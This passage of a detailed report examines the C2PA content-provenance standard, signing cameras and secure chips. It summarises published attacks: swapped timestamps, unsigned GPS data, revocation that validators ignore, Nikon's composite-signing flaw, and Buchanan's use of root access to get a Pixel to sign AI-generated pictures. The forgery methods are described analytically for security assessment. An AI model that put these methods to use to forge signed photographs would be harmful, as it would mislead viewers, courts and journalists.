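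Sources differ on how C2PA awards the levels. C2PA says that its administering authority vets products against "stringent technical and security requirements". According to the Trust Over IP talk from May 2025, applicants would at first declare their own compliance, because audits were complicated and the organisers wanted to launch quickly. Either way, the level describes how well a product is built, not the pictures that the water department opens in it.

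### An outside analysis of the standard

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), is the most thorough outside examination of the system. Nine of the eleven researchers work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). The other two are Krawetz, whose objections to C2PA go back to 2021, and Edward Zieglar of the US National Security Agency. The team studied version 2.2 of the specification, version 0.1 of the conformance program, a selection of validators and Google's Pixel 10 phones, which C2PA lists at the maximum assurance level.

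By the researchers' reading, the specification claims only two security goals:

1. Claim integrity: a validator can detect tampering with the record.
2. Weak file integrity: a validator can detect changes to the file outside the excluded bytes.

They argue that a trustworthy system needs three more:

3. Timestamp agreement: the signing software and the validator agree on the time.
4. Validator consistency: validators that use the same version and trust lists reach the same verdict.
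5. Strong file integrity: a validator can detect a change to any part of the file.

The team tested the design with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, a program that checks protocols for logical gaps. The analyst describes the messages that each party sends and receives, and assumes an attacker who can intercept and alter messages but cannot break the cryptography. The program starts from one party's actions, such as a validator accepting a manifest, and searches for every essentially different way they could have come about. If the signing software and the validator hold different values for the same item in any of these scenarios, the protocol doesn't guarantee agreement on that item. The analysis found that the two always agreed on the assertions but could disagree on the timestamp.

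The team has published the conclusion that C2PA fails all five goals, which sounds worse than the formal result. UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's February talk announcement, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), was milder, saying that C2PA makes assertions tamper-evident but that this is not enough. The harsher conclusion depends on stolen keys. If validators needn't check for revocation, a thief can keep signing convincing records after the owner has reported the theft, and then none of the other guarantees hold. The criticism is sound, but it doesn't mean that someone without a key can rewrite a manifest.

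### Weaknesses open to outsiders

A timestamp can be replaced because the signer signs the claim before sending the signature to the timestamp authority, so nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the timestamp on a picture, and the Verify site showed the altered date without a warning that it might not be the original. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so a replacement from one can only make a picture look newer than it is. That could still discredit a genuine photograph, for example by making it seem to date from after the event it shows. The team suggests putting timestamped statements inside the signed data.

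Some bytes are excluded from the signature partly for privacy, so that a photographer can remove a location later. The Pixel 10 Pro left its GPS coordinates in this unsigned area. When the researchers changed the coordinates in one of its pictures, an approved validator, Proofmode Verify, displayed the false location and reported nothing wrong. Under version 2.3, a validator can return a code for extra exclusions, but the code is only informational. The researchers would sign the whole file and handle removals with additional signatures.

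In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack showed that a flaw in Nikon's Z6 III camera allowed it to sign an AI-made image. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduced Nikon's email to users, in which the company said it had confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued.

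Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, but it almost certainly happened in September. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), published on 22 September, reports that the forged pictures already failed if a user forced a revocation check. The researchers' own summary, dated 23 April 2026, describes a test "over six months" after the revocation, which also fits September better, since November was only about five months earlier.

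Revocation had little effect because validators did not check for it by default. Other checking sites kept accepting the forged images, according to heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle*. Months later, the researchers found that Adobe's Inspect, the tool the British government suggested to readers in October 2026, still reported the signature as valid. Another approved validator, Verifieddit, reported the same picture as invalid, and neither tool reported the revocation.

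C2PA forbids signing software to use full revocation lists, in which an issuer publishes all its revoked certificates together, because they can be large and slow to download. The researchers reply that these lists protect privacy better than individual queries, since a viewer who downloads the whole list doesn't reveal which certificate they are checking. Their argument seems stronger, because large downloads are a real but manageable problem, while the present compromise leaves most viewers with no revocation check at all.

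Validators can also have ordinary software faults. In August 2026 INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, published *CVE-2026-48437* (2026), a notice of improper certificate checking in the Content Credentials software library. INCIBE rated the fault medium severity (5.5) and said an attack would need the victim to visit a malicious web page or use a compromised one.

### Weaknesses that favour a dishonest signer

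The water department has its own key, so it needs none of these attacks. It can backdate a picture by leaving out the outside timestamp and entering a date in April as the claimed time of signing. C2PA describes this claimed time as non-trusted. A validator may compare it with the certificate's dates and with any outside timestamp, but a mismatch produces only an informational code. Binding timestamps more tightly to the record would help only if C2PA also required every record to have a timestamp.

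Revocation is a weaker safeguard against a dishonest key owner than against a thief. An owner whose key is stolen will ask for the certificate to be revoked, but if the owner is the culprit, somebody else has to complain and the issuer has to agree, which is unlikely where the issuer belongs to the same government. Signer and issuer can be closely linked. Nikon, for example, tells photographers to revoke certificates through its own cloud service, and a camera that has not reconnected since the revocation will still show the old certificate as valid. Revocation also applies to the whole certificate, so it cannot single out a doctored photograph unless the certificate was used for no other picture.

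The department might even want its certificate revoked, because an insurer that kept an earlier signed file can use it to prove what the department published. If the department reports that its key was stolen and the issuer revokes the certificate, a validator that checks revocation will reject a file with no outside timestamp. An accepted timestamp is meant to protect signatures made before the revocation, but the issuer states when the revocation took effect and could give a date before the timestamp. An expert could still show that the department's key signed the file, but the insurer would be relying on a picture that public tools mark as invalid.

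Time can have the same effect without any action by the department. Golaszewski and colleagues tested an image from a pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State. It validated in January 2025 but failed a year later in both Verify and Adobe's Inspect, although the file hadn't changed. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. C2PA uses timestamps to address expiry, and since May 2025 a later signer has been able to add one to an existing record. The insurer could therefore protect its copy, but it would have to know that the file lacked a timestamp and add one before the certificate expired.

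The researchers found that one validator could report an image as valid while another reported it as invalid, and that validators could also differ over whether AI had made it. They attribute this to missing version information, rules that let validators ignore malformed fields, and a certification process that doesn't examine a product's source code or how it works. The certification program set no security requirements for validators. Anyone with something to deny can exploit these disagreements. For example, an official whose picture fails in one tool can point to another that accepts it, and both tools may be on C2PA's approved list.

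Checking a picture can also expose the person who checks it. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) reports that services that check uploaded files receive the full file, its provenance data, the user's internet address and the time of the check. Even a checker running on the user's device contacted a server every minute during a session. A journalist investigating a government would not want that government, or a company it can compel, to run the server.

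### What has changed since

The team says Google's Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, dated January 2026, adopted some of its suggestions. Two entries in C2PA's list of changes match the team's complaints about missing information. A manifest can now include the version of the specification its software followed, and signing software can record which trust list it used to check an earlier record. Both are optional, so a validator can't rely on them. The change to the phone probably concerns ordinary camera metadata, such as exposure settings, which the first Pixel 10 software left out of its signed claims.

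Version 2.3 kept the online revocation check optional and added exclusions to another of its hashing methods. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. They still want mandatory revocation checks, timestamps that nobody can swap, protection for the whole file and independent security audits of approved products. C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the study.

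## Signing inside the camera

The water department writes its own publication record, so viewers have to trust the department about the record's contents. With camera signing, a device that another company designed and certified writes the first record. The department controls where the camera points but can't write that record.

### How a key gets into a camera

A signing camera needs its own private key j and public key J, separate from the department's k and K. The private key never has to leave the camera. Only J has to reach a certificate issuer, which signs a statement that J belongs to a genuine camera of a given make.

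Leica's M11-P, the first camera on the market to support Content Credentials, has a dedicated secure chip that holds the private keys, according to The Phoblographer. Leica regards the chip's security as the main difference between its design and signing software. The chip comes with the camera, and the buyer needs no licence.

Other makers add signing to cameras that people already own. Nikon (2025) asked owners of its Z6 III to register with its online service, Nikon Imaging Cloud, apply for a certificate and load it onto the camera. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* requires photographers to install a paid licence and then load a certificate. Sony keeps the keys in a hardware chip. It supplies a free default certificate, but warns that this "does not guarantee the validity of the C2PA signature", and tells anyone who needs that guarantee to get a certificate of the kind found on a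 trust list. Canon (2026) charges for activation, issues the certificates itself and applies timestamps from outside authorities.

In all of these designs, the camera's maker, or an issuer it works with, is the signing authority for the camera's record, not the camera's owner. The department can't create a key that passes for a Leica's, but Leica could, because only a maker's own conduct stops it from having a certificate issued for a key that was never inside a camera. A viewer who relies on camera signatures therefore has to trust the maker and anyone who can give it orders.

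### From light to signature

Between the scene and the signature, a typical camera does four things.

1. The sensor produces the raw readings.
2. A processor develops the readings into a finished file x₀.
3. The camera's software computes d₀ = H(x₀) and builds a claim c₀ around it, much as the department's publishing software does.
4. The camera signs the claim with its private key: s₀ = Sign(j, H(c₀)).

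The signature covers the output of steps 2 and 3 but not step 1, so the software that builds the claim accepts a block of image data without proof that the sensor produced it. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that signing software on an untrusted device can attest only that it "received these pixels and is now signing them", and cannot verify that they came from the sensor. The paper proposes securing the whole path from the sensor to the main processor. Apple's design moves the first signature into the sensor itself.

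A secure chip doesn't close this gap. It stops people from copying j, but it signs whatever hash the camera passes to it.

Cameras also edit images, so a maker has to decide which functions count as taking a picture. According to Nikon's launch notes, images edited in the camera carry no provenance information, and some shooting restrictions apply while signing is on. Nikon had to suspend its service because it misclassified a single function.

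### What the camera's record contains

Canon lists the capture date and time, the location, the equipment and the camera settings. It adds in a footnote that the time comes from the camera's clock and may be wrong.

*C2PA Investigations* (2025) shows how easily a camera can sign a wrong date. The software engineer Rob Pike took a picture with a borrowed Leica M11-P, and the blog's author cropped and brightened it in Adobe Lightroom. The record still showed the camera model and the capture date. The date was wrong because Pike hadn't set the camera's clock, but the signature on it was valid. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture*, which describes work with Canon, Reuters and Leica, compares such a record to a birth certificate. The comparison fits because a birth certificate also gives a date that somebody reported.

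Sony also calls the camera's clock unreliable because operators can change it, so it records a second time from its own server. The photographer can't alter the server's time, which makes it a real obstacle to backdating by the camera's owner, provided that the viewer trusts Sony and checks the server time on Sony's paid Image Validation Site.

Location has a similar weakness on Google's Pixel 10 Pro, where the coordinates sit outside the signed bytes, as Golaszewski and colleagues found.

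Camera makers sometimes claim more than the record can prove. Nikon said that when photographers edit with compliant software, the added information makes it "possible to prove that no misleading edits have been made". That information proves only which edits the software reported. Sony is more careful, and tells individual photographers that its reports verify how a photograph was made, not whether it shows what people claim.

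### The makers at the end of 2026

| Maker | Cameras that can sign | How the camera gets its credentials | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leica | M11-P and several others | Chip built in at the factory | On sale |
| Sony | Ten Alpha and Cinema Line models, and the PXW-Z300 camcorder | Owner installs a licence and a certificate | News organisations: stills and video. Individuals: stills only |
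| Canon | EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II | Paid activation; Canon issues the certificate | For news organisations, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa |
| Nikon | Z6 III | Owner loads a certificate from Nikon's cloud service | Suspended since September 2025 |
| Google | Pixel 10 phones | Keys in the phone's own hardware | In use |

Sony has gone furthest in opening up its system. It began field trials with news organisations in 2023 and opened the system to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, as Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. Individuals pay $24.99 a year for the signing licence. A separate plan lets them issue web reports on their pictures, ranging from one free report a month to 100 a month for $19.99. The version for individuals covers only still images. News organisations can also sign and check video, except for 8K, slow-motion and very high-bitrate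 recordings.

Canon's system is newer and narrower. Reuters tested it on both camera models before the May launch and found that they generated provenance data reliably. Fujifilm and Panasonic have backed the standard but not released anything, according to Stout.

### What the department can no longer do

Suppose the employee's camera signs the picture of the cracked wall at 14:05, the colleague paints out the crack, and the department wants to pass off the new file x′ as the camera's original. The department is in the same position as an outsider tampering with someone else's manifest, because x′ doesn't match d₀ and any change to the claim invalidates the camera's signature. The department can sign a new claim with k, but no certificate identifies K as a camera's key.

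An editor without j, whether a stranger or a member of the department's own staff, cannot make a valid camera signature for an altered picture. Camera signing therefore stops the simplest abuse, altering a picture and then signing it, for any viewer who requires a camera signature that matches the file itself.

Few viewers could insist on a match with d₀, because the department would normally crop and brighten the picture before publishing it, and then even the genuine file wouldn't match. The published file would carry the camera's manifest as part of its history, together with a list of edits signed by the editing program. A viewer without x₀ can check that list only against the small thumbnail in the camera's manifest.

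The camera's signature is much more useful to someone who can obtain x₀, such as a court or an insurer with a right to the department's files. They can check that x₀ is the camera's own file and compare it with the published version. The two official versions of the jail footage had no signed original that both could be compared with.

Sony offers newsrooms a partial substitute, a validation site that can locate altered areas in a still image from a supported camera, estimate how much the image was cropped or brightened, and flag changes beyond set limits. The site does more than an ordinary validator, which only reads the list of edits, but Sony runs it and charges for it. The public instead sees a Camera Verify report, whose issuer chooses what to include beyond some compulsory items.

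### What an institution that owns the cameras can still do

Organisations are already the main customers for signing cameras. Sony sells licences in bulk to organisations, which assign them to staff through an account called a "tenant". Canon says it is exploring uses in government, healthcare and research. If the water department bought such a system, it would decide which employees had signing cameras, which pictures to keep and whether to turn signing on. It could still commit three of the seven abuses listed earlier.

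The department could drop the camera's record (capability 4) by leaving signing off or by publishing a file without the camera's manifest. Signing is optional on these cameras, and Sony's instructions include a step to shoot with the digital signature enabled. Missing records are still too common to arouse suspicion. That might change if an institution announced that all its pictures would carry camera signatures, because a picture without one would then need an explanation.

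It could withhold or select pictures (capability 7). If the camera signs all forty of the employee's pictures, the signature on the one without the crack is valid and contains nothing about the other thirty-nine. Signing inside the camera gives an outsider almost no help here and may do harm, because the misleading picture now has a genuine certificate from a respected maker.

It could stage the scene or photograph a reproduction of it (capability 6). Canon concedes in its article on the system that the cameras cannot flag an image staged before the shot. Stout likewise says of Sony's service that fakes remain possible but have to happen in the camera. This does make faking harder, since plastering over a crack takes longer than retouching a file and several employees may know about it.

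An institution that owns the camera can also try to extract its key with no deadline and no risk of discovery. Researchers have already attacked the secure chips in phones. The designs above mostly assume that the person holding the camera is an honest photographer.

### How camera signing has failed

Before C2PA, Canon and Nikon sold systems for proving that a photograph was unmodified. In December 2010 the Russian security firm ElcomSoft announced that it had broken Canon's, and in 2011 it did the same to Nikon's, according to DIYPhotography's *What is Content Authenticity in photos, and why does it matter?*. After breaking Nikon's system, the firm posted ridiculous images that still passed validation.

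*Photo Crypto Auth*, a set of personal research notes, classifies the Canon failure as a leaked signing key. The system wrongly assumed that a key inside a camera stays secret from people who have the camera. An outsider with such a key can produce signatures that verify just as the camera's do. Today's secure chips are a response to that failure.

They do not address the failure of the Nikon Z6 III, where the key stayed secret throughout. Nikon released the signing function on 27 August 2025. Within days Horshack, the photographer who found the flaw, showed that the camera would sign a composite containing an image it had not taken. His first example was the words "Hacked by Horshack!", and it passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checker. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* notes that the signing camera had captured no meaningful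 part of the picture. In the following weeks he got an AI-made image of a pug flying an airliner signed. It was an exact digital copy of the AI's output, PetaPixel reported, and not a photograph of a screen, so a test for recapture would not have caught it.

Horshack exploited the gap between steps 1 and 3 above, where Nikon had wrongly assumed that everything reaching the signing step came from that camera's own sensor. The cryptography itself was not attacked. A function that combines several exposures let in a picture from elsewhere, and the camera evidently treated the result as a photograph rather than an edit. PetaPixel suggested that the camera could refuse to use unsigned images in composites, or refuse to sign composites at all. Either change would take little work. Nikon shipped neither, which suggests that nobody had gone through the camera's menus to check which functions could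 bring in outside pictures.

A dishonest department that owned one of these cameras could have used the flaw to get the camera's signature on a picture it had already altered, which camera signing is supposed to prevent.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates. The suspension stopped new cameras from joining, but a camera that already had a certificate could go on signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud, which removed the certificate. A dishonest owner could therefore keep signing by staying offline. Nikon told users that the credentials on their images from that period "cannot be used as proof of provenance", which applied to genuine photographs as well as forged ones.

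Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, because it could not change the checking tools that ignored revocation. In *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, heise online expected a full solution to need a firmware update, for which Nikon gave no timetable. The service had still not returned by 2 December 2026, about fifteen months after the suspension.

### Photographing a screen

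Recapture, the photographed screen or print in capability 6, needs no flaw in the camera at all.

In *Scoop* (Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, 2025), 43 students could not distinguish original photographs from recaptures, which were photographs of images on large television screens. Each student judged 16 photographs, half of them recaptures, and knew that some were. The average score was 50.15 per cent, about what guessing would produce. The students came from one university and viewed the pictures on a 14-inch laptop, so experts with larger screens might do better. Ordinary viewers of a news site, who would not be warned about recaptures, would probably do no better than the students.

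To catch photographs of screens, Scoop compares two depth maps. The phone measures the first at the moment of capture by timing reflected light, and stores it with the picture's provenance record. The viewer's computer makes the second with an AI model that estimates, from the picture alone, how far away everything appears to be. A screen is flat even when the image on it appears to have depth, so the software warns the viewer about regions where the two maps disagree. A test for flatness alone would wrongly flag pictures of walls, floors and tables.

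| What the camera photographs | Measured depth | Apparent depth | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real street | Deep | Deep | No |
| A screen showing a street | Flat | Deep | Yes |
| A real wall | Flat | Flat | No |
| A screen showing a wall | Flat | Flat | No |

The researchers tested this on 44 ordinary scenes and 78 recapture scenarios, which included screens, projections and life-size cardboard figures. With an iPhone 14 Pro, the software caught 94.81 per cent of the recaptures. With a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus, it caught 74.03 per cent and wrongly flagged 17.78 per cent of the ordinary scenes. The iPhone's depth sensor uses a different technique from the Samsung's and is aligned with the main camera at the factory, whereas the team had to align the Samsung's by hand.

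The paper gives the iPhone's false-alarm rate as 0.02 per cent, which can't be right as printed. The test used 44 ordinary scenes, each recorded as one photo and one video, so a single false alarm would be more than 1 per cent. The 0.02 is probably a fraction, meaning 2 per cent. That would still be a good result, but a news site checking thousands of pictures a day would get 100 times as many false alarms as the printed rate implies.

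*Scoop* is useful here because, unlike most designs, it treats the camera's owner as the adversary. It acknowledges that it can't catch a recaptured document, such as a doctored contract, because a real contract is also flat. It doesn't handle custom-shaped models either, and the phones' sensors reach only about 8 metres. The first limit applies to the flood-wall picture because the wall is flat. If the employee photographs it square on, a screen showing the same wall without its crack belongs in the last row of the table. The wall would also be out of range from across the river.

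Sony's check also uses depth, which its cameras record along the same line of sight as the picture. This should avoid the Samsung phone's alignment problem. The depth data come from the autofocus system, according to Digital Camera World. Sony's validation software uses them to judge whether the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject or a flat reproduction. Sony says it does this with "a high degree of accuracy" but gives no detection rate. Results for phones can't be used to estimate one, because the sensors and software are different. Stout notes that the check may be inconclusive in some conditions. The PXW-Z300 camcorder doesn't support the check.

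A test that can return "undecided" avoids presenting guesses as findings, but a dishonest owner can exploit that result. If enough genuine pictures come back undecided, an undecided recapture raises no suspicion. Sony hasn't said how often genuine pictures come back undecided, which is the figure a sceptical editor would most need.

Other detectors look for traces that a screen leaves in the picture. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) trained a small neural network on three of them: the wavy interference patterns called moiré, softened edges and uneven lighting. It reached 98.89 per cent accuracy on its test set. The software was designed to stop people from forwarding photographs of protected screens, not to check an institution's pictures, so it blocks suspected recaptures on the sender's own device. But this approach needs no depth sensor, so a viewer could in principle apply it to any published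 photograph, including one from a camera that Sony didn't make. The paper names high-quality recaptures from modern OLED screens as a remaining weakness, and Liu and colleagues warn that most such detectors need training on the particular display panel. An institution that can afford a set of signing cameras could also buy a display that the detector wasn't trained on.

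## Secure chips and the companies that control them

Recapture works even on a camera that functions as its maker intended. The Nikon Z6 III, by contrast, had an internal fault in which software passed the signing step a picture that the camera had not taken. Phone makers try to prevent such faults by having a chip attest to the camera software before that software can get a signing certificate. The chip is a hardware root of trust, meaning every later check depends on its built-in key and code.

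### What the chip does

*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a root of trust into measuring software and protecting secrets. In a phone, this work consists of four functions.

1. It holds the private key j, which nobody can read out. Software that wants a signature sends the chip a hash and gets back the signature.

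2. It measures the start-up. Each program hashes the next one before running it, beginning with code that the maker fixed in the hardware. One common method keeps a running value, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(pᵢ)), where pᵢ is the i-th program to load and ‖ means joining two values end to end. A change to any program changes every later value, so the last value stands for the whole sequence.

3. It attests, which means that it signs a statement about the phone and its software:

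   A = Sign(m, [J, state of the phone, name of the app, u])

Here m is an attestation key whose certificate leads back to the maker. u is a random number supplied by whoever asked for the statement, so that the phone can't reuse an old statement.

4. It runs sensitive code in isolation. ITPro's *100 million Samsung Galaxy devices vulnerable to cryptographic key hack* explains the usual arrangement, which splits a phone's processor into a "Normal World" for Android and its apps and a "Secure World" for code that handles secrets. Newer Android phones can also have a StrongBox, a separate tamper-resistant chip (*Aegon* (2026) describes the difference).

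Phones measure software when it loads. Joia Neto and colleagues point out that current attestation services don't check a program again once it is running. Their prototype adds a protected monitor inside a running app, with between a tenth and a fiftieth of the overhead of monitoring the app from outside. But the monitor still relies on the operating system, and their work excludes compromised phones that still pass attestation.

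### How a camera app gets its certificate

Google's Pixel 10 uses all of this, and the Pixel Camera app on that phone holds C2PA's highest assurance level. Lynch and Hanna (2025) describe the process for Google in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*.

1. The phone starts up and builds a chain of checks from power-on to the operating system.
2. The camera app asks the Titan M2, Google's security chip, to create a new key pair.
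3. An attestation reports that the private key is inside the chip, that the phone started an approved version of Android, how recently its software received security patches, and which app asked for the key.
4. Google's certificate issuer checks the attestation and returns a certificate for J.
5. When the user takes a picture, the app builds the manifest and the chip signs the claim.

The issuer recognises the app partly by its developer's signing certificate, so the check depends on developers keeping their keys secret, which many don't do. *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection* (2026) reports 5,673 compromised app-signing keys in public GitHub repositories, and a compromised key for a car dashboard platform installed in more than 1,100 vehicle models since 2019.

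Each Pixel key signs only one picture. Google chose this for privacy, since two pictures signed with the same key could reveal that one person took both. It also means Google could revoke the certificate of a single forged picture, whereas Nikon had to disown genuine photographs along with forged ones. But an investigator who finds one forgery can't use its certificate to find others from the same phone, and Google says its issuer keeps no records, such as internet addresses, that could tie a certificate to a user.

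The phone can also timestamp pictures while offline. It keeps a clock in a secure area, separate from the clock the user can change, and synchronises it when connected. This would stop a water department employee from backdating a picture by changing the phone's settings. But the timestamp, like Apple's, comes from the same company as the signature.

Lynch and Hanna caution that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, both of which need current security patches.

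### Copying the key and using it in place

An attacker who wants a false picture signed can copy the signing key or get the chip to sign with it. Secure chips mainly prevent copying. Copying is worse, because the thief no longer needs the phone and can sign anywhere for as long as validators accept the certificate.

Researchers have extracted keys from phones too. According to ITPro, a Tel Aviv University team extracted them from the hardware-protected part of Samsung phones, including the latest models at the time, and showed that it could downgrade phones to make them vulnerable. The team targeted keys that protect payments and logins, and its work did not involve photographs. A Secure World runs a lot of software, and a fault in it can expose keys that the hardware was meant to protect. A separate chip is harder to attack. Lynch and Hanna say that the Titan M2 has passed a security certification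 for strong resistance to extracting or tampering with its keys.

Even if a chip keeps its key safe, it signs any hash a permitted program sends. The operating system usually controls which programs have permission, so an attacker with root access, meaning full control of the operating system, can request signatures as if they were the camera app.

Google has tried to design around a compromised operating system before, with its Android Protected Confirmation protocol. Its signatures should prove that the user agreed to a transaction, even if an attacker has root access. *Attacking and Fixing the Android Protected Confirmation Protocol* (2025) describes two design flaws that let such an attacker issue transactions without the user's consent, so the protocol apparently protected the signing key better than the input to it.

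### The August 2026 demonstration

On 25 August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated picture signed as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. The public Content Credentials checker accepted it. YouTube, which Google owns, also wrongly labelled a video he uploaded as "captured with a camera".

In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) says that the secure chip stops an attacker with root access from extracting its signing keys, but that the attacker doesn't need to extract them. Once Buchanan controlled the operating system, he could have the chip sign any data he chose.

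The failed assumption was that attestation would detect a compromised phone. An owner who takes control of an Android phone in the ordinary way must first unlock its bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. Attestation reports the unlocking, and Google then refuses to issue certificates. But an attacker who exploits a security flaw in the running system leaves the bootloader locked and the maker's start-up keys in place, and the phone still reports the security update it started with. Every statement in the attestation is true, so Google's servers issue the certificate. Joia Neto and colleagues describe this gap between checking software when it loads and checking it as it runs.

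An issuer can refuse phones that lack the latest update, because the attestation includes the phone's patch level. But Buchanan says that public exploits existed at the time even for fully patched Pixels, and that new ones were appearing faster than Google could ship fixes, partly because of language models. He had first used a cheap physical attack on the phone's hardware, then switched to a software flaw because it was more convenient.

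He concludes that C2PA on Android is "broken, in a way that cannot be realistically patched". The claim that it is broken is hard to dispute when the phone's owner is the suspect, but the claim that it can't realistically be patched is less certain. His physical attack still worked on Pixels, but a security update blocked it on the Samsung phone he had tried. He thinks such defences are possible in theory but unlikely in practice, which is a prediction about what manufacturers will do.

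The tests also don't quite match the certification, because Google claims the highest assurance level for the app on the Pixel 10, while the phones Buchanan says he tested himself were the Pixel 8a and 9a. Results on the older models still matter because Google announced in May 2026 that it would extend signed video to the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 series, according to Jetstream's *Google Pixel 8, 9, and 10 to Add C2PA Content Credentials* (2026). The Pixel 10 probably has the same weakness, because its attestation also reports how the phone started, but a test on that model would show whether it does.

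His argument most relevant to a dishonest signer is that any moderately well-funded body, from governments to companies that extract data from seized phones, can stockpile exploits that nobody else knows about. Software updates that fix publicly known flaws don't fix these private ones. He calls these bodies "exactly the groups you don't want to be forging C2PA signatures". A police force may already pay for such tools to open suspects' phones, and it could use them undisturbed on its own phones.

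Buchanan says the relevant parties had known of the problems for at least 90 days. The "captured with a camera" label disappeared from his first video on the day he published, apparently because someone at Google had removed it by hand, and he linked to a second video. Neither Google nor C2PA appears to have published a reply. By 2 September Google had added Content Credentials to its Messages app, where a recipient can look up how a picture was made, so more people can now see these records, including false ones. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, notes that the feature doesn't show whether a picture is real.

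### Microsoft's findings on cameras and computers

Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, had reached a related conclusion seven months earlier. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) found that high-confidence results aren't feasible when a conventional offline device, such as an unconnected camera, adds the provenance. They call a result high-confidence if a viewer can verify claims about a picture's origin and changes with certainty under defined conditions. They consider secure areas inside the device's hardware essential.

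Young and colleagues point out that the owner of an ordinary computer can replace or modify any program on it, including the one that writes manifests. Most platforms stop the owner from copying a key, but protections against an unauthorised program using the key are "very limited". They also worry that many unreliable records from such devices would damage the reputation of records signed on well-run servers.

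They thought phones were in better shape. Citing Lynch and Hanna, they wrote that both Android and iOS can distinguish a phone under its owner's full control from a normal one, and can report whether the expected program is running without interference. Buchanan's forgeries are a counterexample on Android. The report does warn elsewhere that states and organised crime will be able to undermine every method it covers, so it does not promise safety against the signers who matter here.

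Moving the signing to a company's servers doesn't solve the problem either. Young and colleagues rate server-based signing as more secure, but they assume that the people who run the service are motivated and trustworthy. If the water department runs it, those people are the ones under suspicion. Young and colleagues also acknowledge that online services won't be available in many high-risk situations, which are often the ones where a picture matters most.

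The report recommends that C2PA ensure certificates accurately represent the security a device offers. After August 2026, that is a good reason for C2PA to reconsider what it promises at its highest level on a phone.

### Protecting the path from the sensor

On a Pixel, image data passes through the operating system before it is signed. *Signing Right Away*, a 2025 design by Yejun Jang, removes the operating system from this path with a protected connection between the sensor and the Secure World. The connection needs protection because in most devices the sensor sends its readings to the processor unencrypted and unauthenticated, so hardware placed on the connection can substitute another picture.

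In Jang's design the sensor and processor first verify each other's identity and agree on a secret session key q. The sensor encrypts each frame Rᵢ, and with it sends a short authentication code:

tᵢ = MAC(q, i ‖ Rᵢ)

MAC is a function that only a holder of q can compute, and i is a counter that goes up with each frame. The processor recomputes the code and rejects the frame if the result differs, or if it has already received that value of i, which would mean somebody was replaying an old frame. Software in the Secure World then decrypts the frame, develops it and signs the finished file. Android receives the picture only after it is signed, so control of Android alone would not be enough to get an AI-generated picture signed.

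Jang and two teammates tried to build this and got only part of the way. They connected a camera sensor to a programmable chip and a small computer, and found that computing the authentication code for one frame of 1920 by 1232 pixels took about 10 million clock cycles. At 30 frames a second, that comes to

10,000,000 × 30 = 300,000,000 cycles per second

which was more than the module could manage on their hardware. Jang concluded that the design needs dedicated cryptographic circuits. In a blog post he was blunter and called the attempt "a failure", with glitchy camera feeds and an unstable pipeline. The rest of the design is a five-stage plan that ends on commercial phones, so nobody has measured its security or its effect on a working camera. The white paper's rating of its own resistance to tampering as "very high" is a prediction. (Jang also discloses that AI wrote some of the text.)

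A comparable design exists as a working prototype, *ProvCam* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024). The paper treats the camera's owner as the adversary, as this problem requires, and argues against relying on a Secure World. Attackers have compromised Secure Worlds before, and an owner could also swap the sensor for a device that supplies false data, or alter the data on its way between chips. ProvCam therefore captures, develops, compresses, hashes and signs a video inside the camera module. When a recording starts, the module resets itself and ignores the phone's processor until the phone signals it to stop.

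The prototype recorded 720p video at 60 frames a second, with negligible delay and less than 1 watt of extra power. But it ran on a development board, and the tamper-resistant package that would protect it from its owner is still a proposal.

| Design | What control of the phone's operating system allows | What the viewer still relies on | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Camera | Signing a false picture | An uncompromised operating system, and Google | In use |
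| *Signing Right Away* | Blocking a picture, if the design works as planned | The Secure World, and the makers of the sensor and processor | Partial, unstable prototype |
| ProvCam | Blocking a recording | The module's sealed package and its maker | Complete prototype on a development board |

Neither research design would stop an employee from photographing a screen.

### What the maker could do

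The last two designs protect against the phone's owner, but every design in the table depends on trusting its maker. In the ProvCam paper, Liu and colleagues explicitly trust the module's manufacturer to embed the key securely, and Joia Neto and colleagues assume that the vendor has implemented attestation properly.

Signing without certificate issuers still leaves this dependence. Diikun (2026), in *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel*, describes how two people can sign a document together by pointing their phones at each other's screens, with no certificate issuer or server at the time of signing. The checking software still needs the phone maker's root certificate, since only that certificate connects a key to a genuine chip. On Android, checking the attestation can also require Google's own service. Diikun does not claim to protect against malware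 with full control of a phone, so the protocol would also fail against Buchanan's attack.

A maker that wanted to deceive viewers could certify a key that was never inside a camera. It could also sign an attestation for a phone that doesn't exist, because the attestation key m gets its authority from the maker. Or it could sign a software update that lets false pictures through, and the start-up check would accept the update because it looks for the maker's approval. In each case a validator would report the same result as for a genuine photograph.

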